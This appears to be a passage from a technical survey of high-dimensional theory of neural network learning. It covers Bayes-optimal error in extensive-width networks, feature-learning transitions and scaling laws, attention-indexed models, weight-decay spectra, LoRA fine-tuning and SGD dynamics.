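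Their universality step uses the rotation from real to Gaussian data that Saeed and Montanari introduced, but here the domain of Gaussianity is a set of matrices with bounded eigenvalues. For the Gaussian problem, they adapted the interpolation proof for generalised linear models from independent weights to rotationally invariant matrices. The theorem gives the Bayes-optimal error, but the claim that GAMP-RIE attains this error on real inputs still assumes that universality also holds for the algorithm's iterates.

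The same work covers *bilinear sequence regression*, a simple model of learning from sequences. Each input is an array of L tokens, each with d Gaussian coordinates. The label depends on one linear function of the whole array, and the function's coefficient matrix is a product of two Gaussian matrices. L grows in proportion to d, and n in proportion to Ld.

### Activations other than the square

For a general activation, the d × d matrix captures only part of the target. Once n is of order d², the student learns the linear part of the activation completely. The quadratic part depends on a matrix like S⋆, weighted by the output weights. The cubic and higher parts involve arrays with order d³ entries or more, too many to learn entry by entry, so the student can learn them only by recovering the individual hidden units.

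Barbier, Camilli and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical mechanics of extensive-width Bayesian neural networks near interpolation*, predicted two phases by combining the replica method with matrix integrals. With few samples, the student matches combinations of the teacher's weights, and its error is the same whether those weights are Gaussian or ±1. With more samples, its hidden units specialise, as in the committee machine. Units with large output weights specialise first, but if all output weights are equal, almost all units specialise together.

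How much the student can gain by specialising depends on the activation. For ReLU units with random output weights, the terms beyond the quadratic one contribute only about 3 percent of the label variance. For tanh, which has no quadratic term, the student does no better than linear regression until it specialises, and so misses 7 percent of the variance.

The replica formula is an approximation, but simulations supported it for both Gaussian and ±1 weights. Barbier and colleagues adapted GAMP-RIE to general activations, and their version stays in the first phase by construction. For some targets, gradient-based training and gradient-based sampling took time exponential in d to find the specialised solution, and for ±1 weights a standard sampler got stuck. Whether GAMP-RIE is the best polynomial-time learner for those targets is open.

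### A staircase of features

Large output weights make hidden units easier to learn, and this has a precise consequence when the weights decay from one unit to the next. In May 2026, Nguyen and Barbier (2026), in *Sharp feature-learning transitions and Bayes-optimal neural scaling laws in extensive-width networks*, studied

y = Σⱼ θⱼ f(⟨wⱼ, x̃⟩) + noise of variance σ²,

where the k weight vectors wⱼ are orthonormal, the output weights θⱼ decrease with j, and their squares sum to 1. They call each wⱼ a feature. The activation f must have no quadratic Hermite term, as is the case for tanh. Its linear part is cheap to learn, so the formulas below leave it out.

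The derivation follows one unit and, as in the analysis of wide committee machines, treats the others as Gaussian noise. Subtracting the student's best prediction of them from the label reduces the variance of this noise to the overall error ε. Unit j then becomes a model with one hidden unit and an effective signal-to-noise ratio sⱼ, which gives

- sⱼ = (n/d)θⱼ²/(σ² + ε);
- qⱼ = the value of q between 0 and 1 that maximises sⱼG(q) + q + log(1 − q);
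- ε = Σⱼ θⱼ²(G(1) − G(qⱼ)).

Here qⱼ is the overlap between the student's and the teacher's version of feature j, and G(q) is the average of f(Z)f(Z′) over standard Gaussians Z and Z′ with correlation q.

For small q, the term q + log(1 − q) is about −q²/2, while G(q) starts at order q³. A small nonzero overlap is therefore never optimal, and the best q must jump from 0. For the cubic activation f(z) = (z³ − 3z)/√6, G(q) = q³, and the overlap jumps from 0 to about 0.65 when sⱼ passes 1.46. As n grows, the features cross the threshold one after another, and the error falls in a series of sudden drops.

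Let k_c be the number of features above the threshold. Each of them adds an error of order d/n, and each of the others adds its full θⱼ². If θⱼ is proportional to j^(−β) with β > 1/2, the second contribution is never larger in order than the first, and

ε = Θ(k_c·d/n),

where Θ means equal up to constant factors. While features remain to be learned, k_c grows like (n/d)^(1/(2β)), so the error falls like n^(1/(2β)−1). For β = 1 this is 1/√n. Once n is well above k^(2β)·d, all k features are learnable and the error falls like 1/n. With n of order d², the outcome depends strongly on how concentrated the output weights are:

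| Output weights | Learnable features | Optimal error |
|---|---|---|
| all of similar size | order d | order 1 |
| power law, β > 1/2 | order d^(1/(2β)) | order d^(1/(2β)−1) |
| exponentially decaying | order log d | order (log d)/d |
| a fixed number nonzero | fixed | order 1/d |

Nguyen and Barbier found that with two hidden layers of widths k₁ and k₂, both proportional to d, the student learns nothing beyond the linear model until n is of order k₁d. After that, the error is of order k₁d/n, whatever the output weights.

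These predictions are not proved. The argument assumes that the noise from the other units is Gaussian and that the overlaps concentrate around fixed values. Nguyen and Barbier checked the equations by sampling from the posterior with d = 200 and k = 100, averaging over nine runs, and the errors and overlaps agreed well with the predictions. However, they started the sampler with the first k_c features equal to the teacher's, so the test supports the predicted overlaps but not the predicted value of k_c.

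They also trained students with Adam, a variant of SGD with adaptive step sizes, on teachers of the same size with β = 1. At n = 2kd, or 40,000 samples, a student narrower than the teacher beat one of full width, because the wider student fitted directions that the data could not determine. Students with about k_c units followed both predicted power laws except at large n, where about 5 percent of the weakest features remained unlearned and the error fell more slowly than 1/n. The cause could be a computational barrier or the training procedure, and the experiments do not show which.

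### The attention-indexed model

The reduction to a d × d matrix also applies to attention, the operation at the core of transformers, the architecture behind large language models. An attention layer receives a sequence of T tokens, each a vector x̃ₐ of length d, and computes a score for every pair. In the *attention-indexed model* of Boncoraglio, Troiani and colleagues (2025), in *Bayes optimal learning of attention-indexed models*, the score is

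hₐᵦ = (x̃ₐᵀSx̃ᵦ − δₐᵦ Tr S)/√d,

where δₐᵦ is 1 if a = b and 0 otherwise, and the label is any function of the T × T table of scores. The matrix is S = WWᵀ/√(kd), where W is d × k and serves as both the "key" and the "query" matrix of the layer (*tied* attention). The width k is again proportional to d, whereas earlier solvable models of attention needed it to be fixed. A network with several attention layers fits the same form, with one matrix and one table of scores per layer.

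The model is the quadratic network when there is one token and the output is linear. A sequence of T tokens gives T(T+1)/2 different scores, each a separate measurement of the same matrix, so state evolution sums the contribution of each pair.

The usual output is the softmax, which turns each row of scores into positive weights that sum to 1. It determines a row only up to a common shift. Since the table is symmetric, the T unknown shifts reduce to one, and a sequence provides T(T+1)/2 − 1 useful measurements. For k ≤ d, perfect recovery therefore requires

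n > (kd − k²/2)/(T(T+1)/2 − 1).

With T = 2 and k = d/2, the threshold is 0.1875d² sequences, and it would be a third lower if the scores were fully visible. It does not depend on how sharply the softmax concentrates on the largest score, as long as the sharpness is finite. In the limit where the output shows only which score in each row is largest, the error never reaches zero and falls roughly like 1/α₂. In this limit, for T = 2 and a width much smaller than d, learning of any kind starts at n ≈ 0.563kd.

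Boncoraglio and colleagues derived these results with the replica method and expect Xu and colleagues' proof to extend to them. Their AMP algorithm followed the predictions at d = 100. With several layers, the denoiser must separate matrices with correlated noise, and no exact formula for this is known.

### The spectrum of a trained attention layer

Practitioners train W by minimising a loss, usually with weight decay, which adds λ‖W‖² to it. In September 2025, Boncoraglio, Erba and colleagues (2025), in *Single-Head Attention in High Dimensions*, worked out what this does to a single tied layer. Since ‖W‖² is the trace of WWᵀ, weight decay penalises the sum of the eigenvalues of the learned matrix. This is the matrix counterpart of the LASSO penalty, and it leads to the counterpart of soft thresholding. In the limit, the learned matrix has the same eigenvalue distribution as

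η · max(0, S⋆ + δG − εI),

where the maximum acts on the eigenvalues, G is a symmetric Gaussian matrix, and the numbers η, δ and ε solve a six-variable optimisation problem. Training adds noise to the teacher's matrix, subtracts a constant from its eigenvalues, and sets the negative ones to zero. The noise comes from having finitely much data.

This formula reproduces patterns seen in trained transformers, such as many eigenvalues at zero, a bulk and a few isolated large values. It also predicts that extra width is harmless once k exceeds the number of surviving eigenvalues. When the teacher's rank k₀ is much smaller than d, training W needs on the order of k₀d sequences, while training S directly with a penalty on its squared entries needs on the order of d².

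Ordinary training is convenient but needs somewhat more data than Bayes-optimal estimation. For noiseless labels, T = 2, k₀ = d/2 and vanishing weight decay, the formulas of Boncoraglio and colleagues give perfect recovery at n ≈ 0.211d², compared with the Bayes-optimal 0.1875d².

If the teacher's eigenvalues decay like i^(−γ) with γ > 1/2, training recovers them from largest to smallest. With suitable weight decay, the error above its plateau falls like n^(−1+1/(2γ)) for n between d and d². For γ = 0.75, this is n^(−1/3). Nguyen and Barbier found the same exponent, with β in place of γ.

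The formulas for the error and the spectrum have a proof sketch and rely on a stability condition that held numerically in every case shown. The scaling laws also rely on the conjecture that the same equations hold when n is not of order d². Simulations with Adam at d between 100 and 400 agreed with the theory.

### Fine-tuning a frozen layer

*High-Dimensional Theory of LoRA Fine-Tuning in a Solvable Attention Model* (Duranthon, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, June 2026) uses this description as the first stage of a two-stage problem. LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a popular way to adapt a large model to a new task, freezes the trained weights and learns only a low-rank addition to them. In the paper's model, pre-training learns Ŝ from on the order of d² sequences. Fine-tuning then learns a rank-one term ŵŵᵀ from on the order of d sequences, on a task whose teacher has an additional rank-one part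 w⋆w⋆ᵀ.

With a linear output and fresh fine-tuning data, pre-training matters only through an effective noise variance,

Δ/2 + Tr[(Ŝ − S⋆)²]/d,

where Δ is the variance of the pre-training noise. For the softmax, this quantity still captures most of the effect. Multiplying the frozen matrix by a well-chosen constant lowers the effective noise without retraining. A similar reduction comes from choosing which sequences to label, by picking those whose frozen scores are close to zero.

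If the fine-tuning sequences come from the pre-training set, the pre-training weight decay that minimises test error differs from the one that best recovers w⋆. A pre-trained layer that has memorised its data leaves almost no residual noise on those sequences, so ŵ aligns best with w⋆ as the weight decay goes to zero. The test error also depends on the frozen matrix's errors on new inputs, and it is lowest at a weight decay of about 0.3 in the example that Duranthon and colleagues plot, with T = 2, n = 0.2d² and 3d fine-tuning sequences. Simulations at d = 1000 agreed with the formulas. As with the autoencoders of the previous section, choosing the weight decay by test loss would give a worse representation. These formulas also rest on stability conditions checked numerically and are not theorems.

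### Training dynamics

Part of the theory of attention training is rigorous. *High-Dimensional Learning Dynamics of Attention-Indexed Models* (Xu, Sagitova and colleagues, September 2026) proves that, with Gaussian tokens, the expected loss depends on finitely many traces of the weight matrices and their pairwise products. The proof assumes that no singular value dominates, which again makes the scores Gaussian.

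The path of online SGD is more complicated because, in tied attention, the gradient with respect to W multiplies the current matrix S by other matrices. The change in Tr[SS⋆] therefore involves traces of three matrices, whose change involves traces of four, and so on. Xu and colleagues proved that, for smooth losses, small enough steps and strong enough weight decay, the full set of traces follows a deterministic system of differential equations over a fixed rescaled time. Keeping only products up to a certain length gives an approximation whose error shrinks exponentially with that length.

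Whether SGD starts learning depends on how the attention matrix S is parameterized. If SGD updates S directly, it can remain at an uninformative starting point even with order d² log d samples. With S = WWᵀ, that many samples are enough for weak recovery under a mild condition. Since WWᵀ has no negative eigenvalues, its overlap with a teacher of the same form is positive from the start, which breaks the symmetry. With separate key and query matrices, S = UVᵀ, the average score changes quickly and the overlaps change slowly. Weak recovery with order d² log d samples then depends on whether the quick change breaks the symmetry before the slow learning begins.
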